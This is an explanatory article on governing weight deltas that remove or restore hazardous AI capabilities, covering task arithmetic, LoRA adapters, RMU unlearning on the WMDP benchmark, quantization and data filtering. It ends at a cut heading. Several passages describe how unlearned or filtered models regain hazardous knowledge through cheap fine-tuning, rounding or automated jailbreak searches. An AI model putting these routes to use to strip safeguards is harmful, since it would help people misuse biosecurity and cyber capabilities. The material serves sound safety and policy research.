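# Governing weight deltas that can remove or restore hazardous AI capabilities

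## What a weight delta is and how it removes or restores a capability

A weight delta is the numerical difference between two versions of an AI model. A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Further training produces a second list of the same length, and subtracting the first list from the second, number by number, gives the delta. Anyone who has the delta and one version of the model can reconstruct the other by adding or subtracting.

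This reversibility matters when the change concerns a hazardous capability, meaning one that would seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks. If a developer removes such a capability from a model and releases the result for public download, anyone who downloads it needs only the delta between the two versions to restore the capability. Governments, developers and hosting sites have to decide whether to control the delta itself or only the two models.

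### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, a developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and costs far less. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a chatbot announcement by a group of mostly university researchers, reports that pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA model took 135,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning it into the chatbot Vicuna took eight processors one day and cost about $300.

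Developers also use fine-tuning to install safeguards, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A safeguard stops a model from using or revealing a capability, but the capability may still be there. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add further checks that users cannot change. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and modify its weights, including the safeguards trained into them. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) described the safeguards of the time as fragile and easy to remove.

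Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal. It changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never trained on the unwanted material, without the expense of training one, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024). The survey sets three tests: the model should stop producing the targeted material, stop producing similar material that was not included in the unlearning process, and behave as before on everything else.

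### The arithmetic

Call the original model B, for base model, and the changed model U. The delta is

D = U − B

and the same equation rearranges to U = B + D and B = U − D. Anyone who holds two of the three can compute the third, at the cost of one addition or subtraction per weight. No training run is necessary, and no training data.

For example, suppose a toy model has three weights, B = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). A developer fine-tunes a copy of B on hazardous text, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get t = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). The delta between a model and the same model fine-tuned on one task is usually called a task vector. The developer can use t in several ways.

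- Subtracting t from B gives the unlearned model U = (1.6, −1.1, 0.7). The unlearning delta D is therefore −t, or (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2).
- Adding t to U restores B exactly.
- Adding t to B gives (2.4, −0.9, 0.3), a model with more of the capability than the original had.

So the same three numbers weaken, restore or strengthen the capability, depending on the sign and on the model that receives them.

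Removing a capability by subtracting a weight delta often works in real networks, even though billions of weights interact and no single weight stands for a skill. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors, the weight deltas produced by fine-tuning a model on a task. They fine-tuned image-recognition models on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs, and then subtracted each task vector from the original model. In their largest model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had little effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector, which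 reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with almost no loss of fluency.

Adding two task vectors from the image tasks to one model also worked, keeping 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks tend to be nearly at right angles, which would explain why adding or removing one does little harm to performance on other tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as an assumption of the method. Networks are highly nonlinear, and combining task vectors can produce behaviour that simple addition would not predict.

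Subtraction may not remove enough of a capability. A developer worried about pathogens would want accuracy much nearer zero than 19.0%. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, tried roughly the same procedure as the toy example on three language models with up to 13 billion weights. They trained each model to give harmful answers and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original. Plain subtraction left some of the harmful knowledge in place, so they widened the range of harmful behaviour that the model learned before the subtraction, which cut the rate of harmful answers much further. To make a safer model this way, the developer must first produce a delta that makes the original model more harmful, and somebody has to delete or guard that file.

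### Adapters and the size of a delta

A plain delta is as large as the model, because it holds one number for every weight. Most of the deltas that people share are much smaller, mainly because of a method called low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) kept the original weights frozen and trained a compact description of the change instead. The result is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load together with the base model.

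Much of a language model consists of rectangular grids of weights called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers, and so does an ordinary delta for it. LoRA uses fewer numbers by writing the delta as the product of two thin matrices, one with 4,096 rows and r columns and the other with r rows and 4,096 columns. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, which is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. At rank 16, a value that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, uses as an example in its documentation, the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 of the full matrix. The adapter can express only changes with a simple structure, but that is enough for fine-tuning surprisingly often.

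The saving can be even larger for a whole model, since a developer may adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two types of matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. This shrank the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, small enough to send in one or two emails. They also noted that a user can merge an adapter into the base and later subtract it to recover the base, so the arithmetic above applies unchanged to adapters.

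Deltas from ordinary fine-tuning shrink less. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) compressed the difference between the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to about 3 gigabytes, 5.24 times smaller than the full model. Applying it to a base model took 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds to load the complete fine-tuned model. Engineers routinely use deltas to save disk space and loading time, so a legal definition that covered every delta would also cover a lot of ordinary storage.

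### Why recovery is usually approximate

In theory, B = U − D is exact, but computers keep only a few digits of each weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1.0 leaves it at 1.0. Merging an adapter into a model and then subtracting it therefore produces a model very close to the original, but seldom an exact copy. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user complained that merging had visibly changed a model's internal values, and the reply was that some loss of precision is inevitable.

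Engineers can compute a delta that restores a model exactly. *ZipNN* (2024), a compression method, does this with XOR, an operation that compares two files bit by bit and marks where they differ. Applying the marks to either file yields the other. *ZipLLM* (2025) uses XOR to store fine-tuned models, which differ so little from their bases that the difference file compresses well. The same XOR delta converts the hazardous model into the safe one and back, without a change of sign.

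Coarser rounding can undo unlearning even when no delta is present. People who run models on modest hardware often compress the weights to 4 bits each, which leaves very few possible values. Suppose that in the toy model only multiples of 0.25 are available. The second weight was −1.0 before unlearning and −1.1 after it, and both round to −1.0, so the change disappears. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain why this happens to most weights in some unlearned models. Developers keep unlearning changes tiny to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and the steps in a 4-bit format are about 16 times as wide as in an 8-bit one. If most weights round to the same values as before unlearning, the compressed model is nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original and regains the forgotten knowledge.

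Their remedy was to put the unlearning into a LoRA adapter, which tolerates larger changes, and merge the adapter into the model before compressing it. In a test on passages from the Harry Potter novels, this improved a measure of leftover traces of the removed text after 4-bit compression from −25.68 to −5.86 for one of the unlearning methods, where 0 is ideal. The test used one 7-billion-weight model and did not cover hazardous knowledge, but the mechanism is arithmetic and does not depend on the subject matter.

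A delta can be added to a model other than the one it came from only if both have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of weights, and even then it may not help much. But in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the delta that turns the base version of Llama 3.0 into a chat model to the base version of Llama 3.1, with large gains. The score on a test of following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, higher than the 80.5 of Meta's own chat version of 3.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 56.6 to 79.8.

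Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are evidently closely related. For a harder test, Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and applied the resulting deltas to the other snapshots. One late snapshot scored 64.5 on GSM8K on its own. Adding the delta from the next snapshot raised its score to 72.9, not far below the 75.7 from direct fine-tuning. When they added the delta from the earliest snapshot instead, the score fell to 27.5. Fine-tuning that damaged model then raised its score to 77.8, slightly better than fine-tuning alone.

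Nobody can yet reliably predict which transfers will work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) calls this an open question but reports a preliminary finding that transfer was more reliable when the borrowed delta pointed in roughly the same direction as the change that training the target model itself would have produced. This is only a correlation, and checking whether the directions match requires training the target model anyway. For governance, this means that a restriction naming one base model may miss a delta that also works on related models, and that a delta that looks dangerous on the model it was made for may be useless on others.

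### Three kinds of delta

The word covers changes that do very different things, and the difference matters more for policy than the size or format of the file.

A delta that weakens safeguards makes the model refuse fewer hazardous requests but leaves its knowledge roughly unchanged. It can unlock a hazardous capability that the base model already has, but it does not add one that the base model lacks.

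A delta can add knowledge that the base model lacks, such as a skill learned from specialist data, in which case the delta itself contains the hazardous content. Chan and colleagues worried mainly about this case, because fine-tuning lets people add capabilities to a downloadable model without paying for pretraining. Their example was a chemical attack. They thought the models of 2023 were too weak to help with one, and their argument was about the next generation. They also said that separate groups might each fine-tune one part of a skill and combine the results, but admitted this was highly speculative at large scale.

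Unlearning produces a delta that removes knowledge. Adding this delta to the original model is a safety measure, and many developers would gladly publish the file. Subtracting it from the unlearned model brings the knowledge back, so the same file can serve as a restoring delta, meaning any delta that brings back a capability a developer removed, suppressed or left out. A rule based only on the effect of adding a delta to the model named on its label would classify this file as harmless.

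Fine-tuning on hazardous material may teach a model new facts and weaken its refusals at the same time. The resulting weight delta has no labels showing which numbers caused which effect.

### When secrecy protects anything

Keeping a delta secret is worthwhile only if people cannot compute it themselves, which depends on which of the two models they already have.

| | U is public | U is secret |
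|---|---|---|
| **B is public** | Secrecy protects nothing. Anyone can subtract B from U and obtain D. | Secrecy protects U. This matters if U is the more hazardous model. If U is an unlearned version of B, the hazard is already public in B. |
| **B is secret** | Secrecy protects B. If U is an unlearned release, a leaked D turns it back into the hazardous original. | D alone rebuilds neither model. It becomes useful once either of them leaks, or if it works on a public relative. |

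The most worrying case for a developer is the lower left cell, where the hazardous original stays in-house and the unlearned version is public. The delta is then as sensitive as the original model, because an outsider who steals it can combine it with the public version to recover the original, and it may be a much smaller file to steal. A developer who publishes a model and later replaces it with an unlearned version is in the upper left cell. Other people already have copies of the first release, so guarding the delta achieves nothing.

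The table holds only if subtracting the delta is the only way to restore the capability. If an outsider can also restore it by fine-tuning U for a few hundred dollars, keeping the delta secret delays them only by the time that fine-tuning takes. Only experiments on unlearned models can show how much retraining costs.

### The LLaMA deltas of 2023

People have already published deltas as separate objects, for reasons unrelated to hazardous capabilities. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly online.

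In mid-March 2023 a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that it had fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, and the group held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). It later published only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues how open models are, records that Alpaca's weights "are published through a diff" because the model derives from LLaMA.

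Vicuna followed on 30 March in the same form. According to FastChat, the project's code repository, the team released the first version as delta weights to comply with the LLaMA licence. The delta was useless without the original LLaMA weights, which users had to get elsewhere. Users then ran a short script to add the delta to those weights. This required no training, and for the 13-billion-weight model it needed about 60 gigabytes of memory.

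In the table's terms, both models were officially secret and the delta was public. The Vicuna team published only the delta to avoid redistributing Meta's weights. This restricted access to Vicuna only if LLaMA was hard to get, and LLaMA had already leaked by the time the delta appeared. Anyone with a leaked copy could build Vicuna as easily as an approved researcher could. Starting with version 1.3 in June 2023, the team released the complete merged weights instead.

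## The WMDP unlearning experiments

An unlearning delta is worth guarding only if the capability is hard to restore without it. The best-known attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from open-weight models comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a test of such knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and an unlearning method called RMU.

### What the benchmark measures

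The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

A public test of weapons knowledge could easily spread that knowledge, so the question writers asked about precursors, related topics and components of the dangerous knowledge, such as expert-level virology. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers checked the set against United States export controls.

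This caution raises a doubt about the test, since a model could lose the nearby knowledge and keep the dangerous part. To check this privately, Li and colleagues used 122 sensitive biosecurity questions they had removed while writing the test. The model they tested was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, though it comes from one model and one subject.

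A model that scores near chance probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because picking the right option does not require combining facts into a workable plan.

### How RMU works

RMU is short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its own input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The training objective has two parts:

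L = L_forget + α · L_retain

- L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed target. The target is a random direction multiplied by a constant that makes it large. Lowering this term pushes the activations towards noise that later layers cannot easily process.
- L_retain is the average squared distance between the new model's activations and the original model's activations on ordinary text. Lowering it keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place.

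α sets how much weight preservation gets relative to forgetting. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected general biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text had little in common with the text to be forgotten, because similar text retaught the model some of what it was meant to lose. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

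The WMDP unlearning experiments changed weights in only three layers. All other weights are identical in the original and unlearned models, so the unlearning delta is mostly zeros and would compress into a file far smaller than the model.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is an exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

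| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Li and colleagues tried three of them on Zephyr, and the one that reduced the biosecurity score most only got it down to 43.8 and lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8.

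RMU did more damage to subjects close to the hazardous material than the MMLU average shows. Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4 to 25.9, which is chance level, and its score on computer security fell from 65.0 to 45.0. Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security. College biology dropped only about five points in both models. RMU had removed introductory material that a medical student or a network administrator would want, along with the hazardous material.

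### Erasure and suppression

Erasure removes hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, while suppression leaves it there but keeps it out of the model's answers. Either can make a model fail a test of that knowledge, with the same score.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) provides a very clear example of suppression. The method redirects Zephyr's activations while the model is running and changes none of its weights, so the weight delta is zero. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10 to 26.47, slightly lower than with RMU, and MMLU fell by less than one point.

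Evaluators can look for suppressed knowledge by asking the same question in a different form, or by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations. They can also train the model further and measure how quickly the skill returns, since a fast return suggests that the knowledge was never removed.

RMU did well on the first checks. Probes performed only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusals broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that a method that changes three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an unlearned model further, its score on the cybersecurity questions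 recovered.

The WMDP Benchmark disclosed this and did not treat it as a refutation. RMU was designed mainly for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before serving a model to customers. For open-weight models, the paper claimed only that unlearning would prevent misuse of the model as released, and it explicitly said that unlearning did not address relearning.

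Later tests by other researchers recovered much of the suppressed knowledge at low cost.

Even true erasure may not be enough to keep a capability from being restored. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model contains no information about a dataset, because the dataset played no part in its training, and a single training step still produces the related skill. How fast a model learns something depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what information they hold. For anyone deciding whether to release a model, measuring how hard the capability is to recover is therefore more useful than determining whether the knowledge is gone.

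### The 2025 survey

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reviewed the field a year after WMDP and were pessimistic about using unlearning to control capabilities. They concluded that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities, and that models relearn them quickly, sometimes from small amounts of harmless, unrelated data. They considered unlearning more promising for privacy, where the task is to remove the influence of identifiable records.

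Barez and colleagues based their main argument on the difference between knowledge and capability. A fact about one person may be fairly localised in a model, but the ability to attack a computer system draws on programming, networking and general reasoning. A useful model needs all three, so they remain after unlearning, and the model may be able to use them to rebuild the removed skill. Removing them as well would damage legitimate uses. Barez and colleagues also pointed out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes, so unlearning can weaken other safety measures.

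The side effects are well supported, for example by the virology scores above. The claim about rebuilding is more argument than finding, because the survey describes plausible ways a model could reassemble a removed skill from harmless parts but doesn't measure how often that happens or how good the result is. Barez and colleagues concluded that unlearning is one component of a broader safety framework.

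### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Developers of newer methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that outside teams had confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and that models protected by longer-lasting methods tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. The paper adds that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

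*SAUL* (2026) shows how much general ability unlearning can remove. Every method in its comparison lowered Zephyr's average WMDP score to about 25%. Three of them left MMLU accuracy between 53.5% and 54.2%, but a fourth, built to resist relearning, left it at 41.4%.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026), Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as geography facts and the ability to program in Perl, from models with up to 8 billion weights. They wanted a method that was selective, survived attack and spared neighbouring skills, but no method they tested met all three criteria. Their deepest RMU edits made a model much worse at completing geography statements, but when they changed the form of the question, it still recognised the correct answer every time.

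In the Perl experiments, Proud and Fram first changed all the layers at once. The share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, so they had almost no chance to stop before related skills suffered. When they changed a single layer, performance fell more slowly and they could stop in time, but the model regained at least half of its lost performance after very little retraining. They concluded that unlearning after training cannot by itself justify releasing an open-weight model.

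The strongest recent results come from a method that starts much earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small language models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They first removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured resistance by how much medical text each finished model had to be trained on before it predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on all the data.

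The next table gives that amount relative to a model that only had the documents removed from its training data. The RMU figures are for the same model with RMU added after training.

| Model size (weights) | RMU after training | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.34 times | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 1.43 times | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 1.40 times | 13.53 times |
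| 1.03 billion | 1.47 times | 20.36 times |

The benefit of early suppression grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. In the largest model, early suppression also did about half as much damage as RMU to performance on biology questions. Of the subjects Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, biology was the closest to the suppressed material.

The twentyfold increase is less reassuring in absolute terms, because it raised the amount of text needed from 0.10 million to only 2.09 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the attacker needs roughly one ten-thousandth of the original training text. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards. If the trend continued to models a hundred times larger, the amount of text needed could become a real obstacle, but nobody has shown that it does. Results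 for medical knowledge also may not apply to the skills that worry governments.

### When the delta is worth guarding

If a developer keeps the hazardous original secret and releases the unlearned version, guarding the delta only forces an outsider to retrain the public model to recover the capability. If that takes $50 and an afternoon, elaborate security for the file protects very little, and a law against sharing it would be easy to get around. On the evidence so far, most unlearning applied after training is about this easy to reverse.

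The delta is somewhat more valuable than that for two reasons. It restores the original model almost exactly, whereas retraining may restore only part of a skill. It also means the outsider doesn't have to find suitable training data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining such data is a serious bottleneck. If it is, the delta could matter even where computing is cheap.

If recovering a capability is hard, the delta is worth guarding closely because it lets anyone who has it bypass the defence entirely. This means the delta becomes more sensitive as unlearning improves. The same applies to restoring deltas that outsiders make themselves. The first person to bring a capability back by retraining has to do all the work, but can save the result as an adapter that everyone else only has to download. The case for controlling the sharing of such files is therefore stronger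 when recovery is harder.

A developer who suppresses a hazardous capability during pretraining never has a version of the model with that capability, unless they train one separately for comparison, and so has no unlearning delta that could leak. Someone else could still make a restoring delta.

All of this depends on an estimate of how difficult it is to recover the removed capability. That estimate can only fall, because a developer measures recovery with the attacks available on the day of release, and better ones may appear after the weights are public.

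### Publishing both checkpoints

Li and colleagues released their unlearned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) along with their code and data. Other developers had already released the original models, so the release also made the unlearning deltas public. This gave attackers practically nothing, since they could already download the original Zephyr model.

With the checkpoints from before and after unlearning, researchers can verify the reported scores, look for damage the original team did not test for, and work out what the method changed. Barez and colleagues cite one such analysis of RMU, which attributed a significant part of its effect to noise that the model adds when it detects a hazardous context, rather than to the removal of knowledge. An outsider with only the "after" scores would have had trouble discovering this. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that the field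 needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Some researchers limit what they release anyway. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) states that its release includes no new checkpoints or hazardous datasets. When the base model is already public, withholding an unlearned checkpoint adds little security and makes the claimed resistance to relearning harder to check.

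The scientific case for releasing a delta is much weaker when the original model is secret and hazardous, because anyone with the unlearned model and the delta can reconstruct the original. Li and colleagues suggested a form of restricted access that fits this situation: ordinary users get the unlearned model, while approved virologists, security professionals and testers can use the original through the developer's servers. Independent testers could compare the two models there without the developer releasing the delta.

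Li and colleagues supplied three exercises in which researchers remove economics, law or physics from a model and try to leave the other subjects intact. Because these subjects are harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, a team can safely publish the checkpoints from both before and after the removal.

Anyone who publishes a pair should include the files that people will run. Proud and Fram found that even rounding from training precision to the usual 16-bit release format can erase gentle unlearning. In some of their early Perl runs, the unlearning effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the training versions, although part of the gap may come from the arithmetic used during testing. A delta computed from the training versions would have described a safer model than the one available for download.

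## Models trained without hazardous data, or with it in separable parts

Unlearning tries to remove something a model has already learned. Developers can avoid having to do this by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, or by steering what the model learns from it into a small set of weights and removing those weights afterwards. Steering, unlike filtering, deliberately produces a weight delta.

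### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Every model had the same architecture and trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens, so the differences between them come mostly from the filtering.

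The filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. Li and colleagues had collected those documents for the WMDP work. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous biology. Filtering all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

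O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter was just as strict in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

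Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, so some of the accuracy in the earlier unlearning experiments may reflect good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the test. One dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

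| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, possibly because models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering makes models better.

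These models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the full biosecurity test, well below the scores of the chat models in the WMDP experiments, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. They used circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text, and a variant that also trains the model against attacks on its activations. Under ordinary questioning, circuit breaking and filtering performed similarly, with circuit breaking ahead when the answer options were shown and filtering ahead when they were hidden.

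O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on up to 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the hazardous capability by accident.

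The barrier to reversing the safeguard is low in absolute terms. The fine-tuning used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for someone who already has suitable data, one such run costs about $50 and reversing the safeguard costs under $100.

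O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the real obstacle. Citing the high cost of the WMDP datasets and questions, they guessed that good hazardous training data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They didn't test this, and they admitted that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do. As a precaution, they published their models but not the documents the filter removed.

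Filtering training data more finely can remove more knowledge while doing less harm to performance on neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computation. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers a common worry that a model must know a subject to recognise a dangerous request about it.

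### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then given the text in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues noted that if a model can search for such documents, a person usually can too, so the model may add little.

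Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere in the data. A review by Casper and colleagues found that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. The review left open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much of the same material.

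### Evo 2 and models of biological sequences

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its makers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. They wanted to keep the public model from helping anyone design viruses that infect people. The exclusion weakened its predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models.

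Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing performance. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-weight version on genomes of human-infecting viruses and a control copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, but withheld some details of the method. The first copy became much better at predicting the genomes it had trained on, but only slightly better on viruses held back for testing, where its lead over the control was not statistically significant. On a task about mutations in a virus that neither copy had seen, the first copy scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool.

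Recovery was therefore partial, and the specialised tool was still better for that one task. Black and colleagues replied that a single fine-tuned model might serve many tasks they had not tried. They had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

In a separate test, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning Evo 2 quickly improved its predictions about close relatives of the viruses in the new data but transferred poorly to more distant ones. On another task, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was close to the correlation for a model trained without filtering, but Wei and colleagues considered the result too modest to make Evo 2 a real-world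 threat.

More surprisingly, they found that a simple probe of the original model's activations reached 0.159 with no fine-tuning. Evo 2 apparently already had some of the relevant knowledge, even though its makers had excluded the viruses from its training data, so a delta would not need to restore that part.

Neither team could determine how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, because no unfiltered version exists. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, so the filter's effect was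 uneven across viruses.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance but slightly reduced performance on other proteins. This cost $47 to $79 in processor time for the largest model and less for smaller ones. Larger models needed a larger share of the original training text to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found for language models, so it is hard to say how durable filtering would be in much larger models.

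The argument that data is the bottleneck is weaker here because the excluded viral sequences are in public databases. A lack of skill may still stop some people, but *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that language models can now help users remove such safeguards. It describes filtering as slowing or deterring misuse without blocking it.

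### Steering knowledge into removable weights

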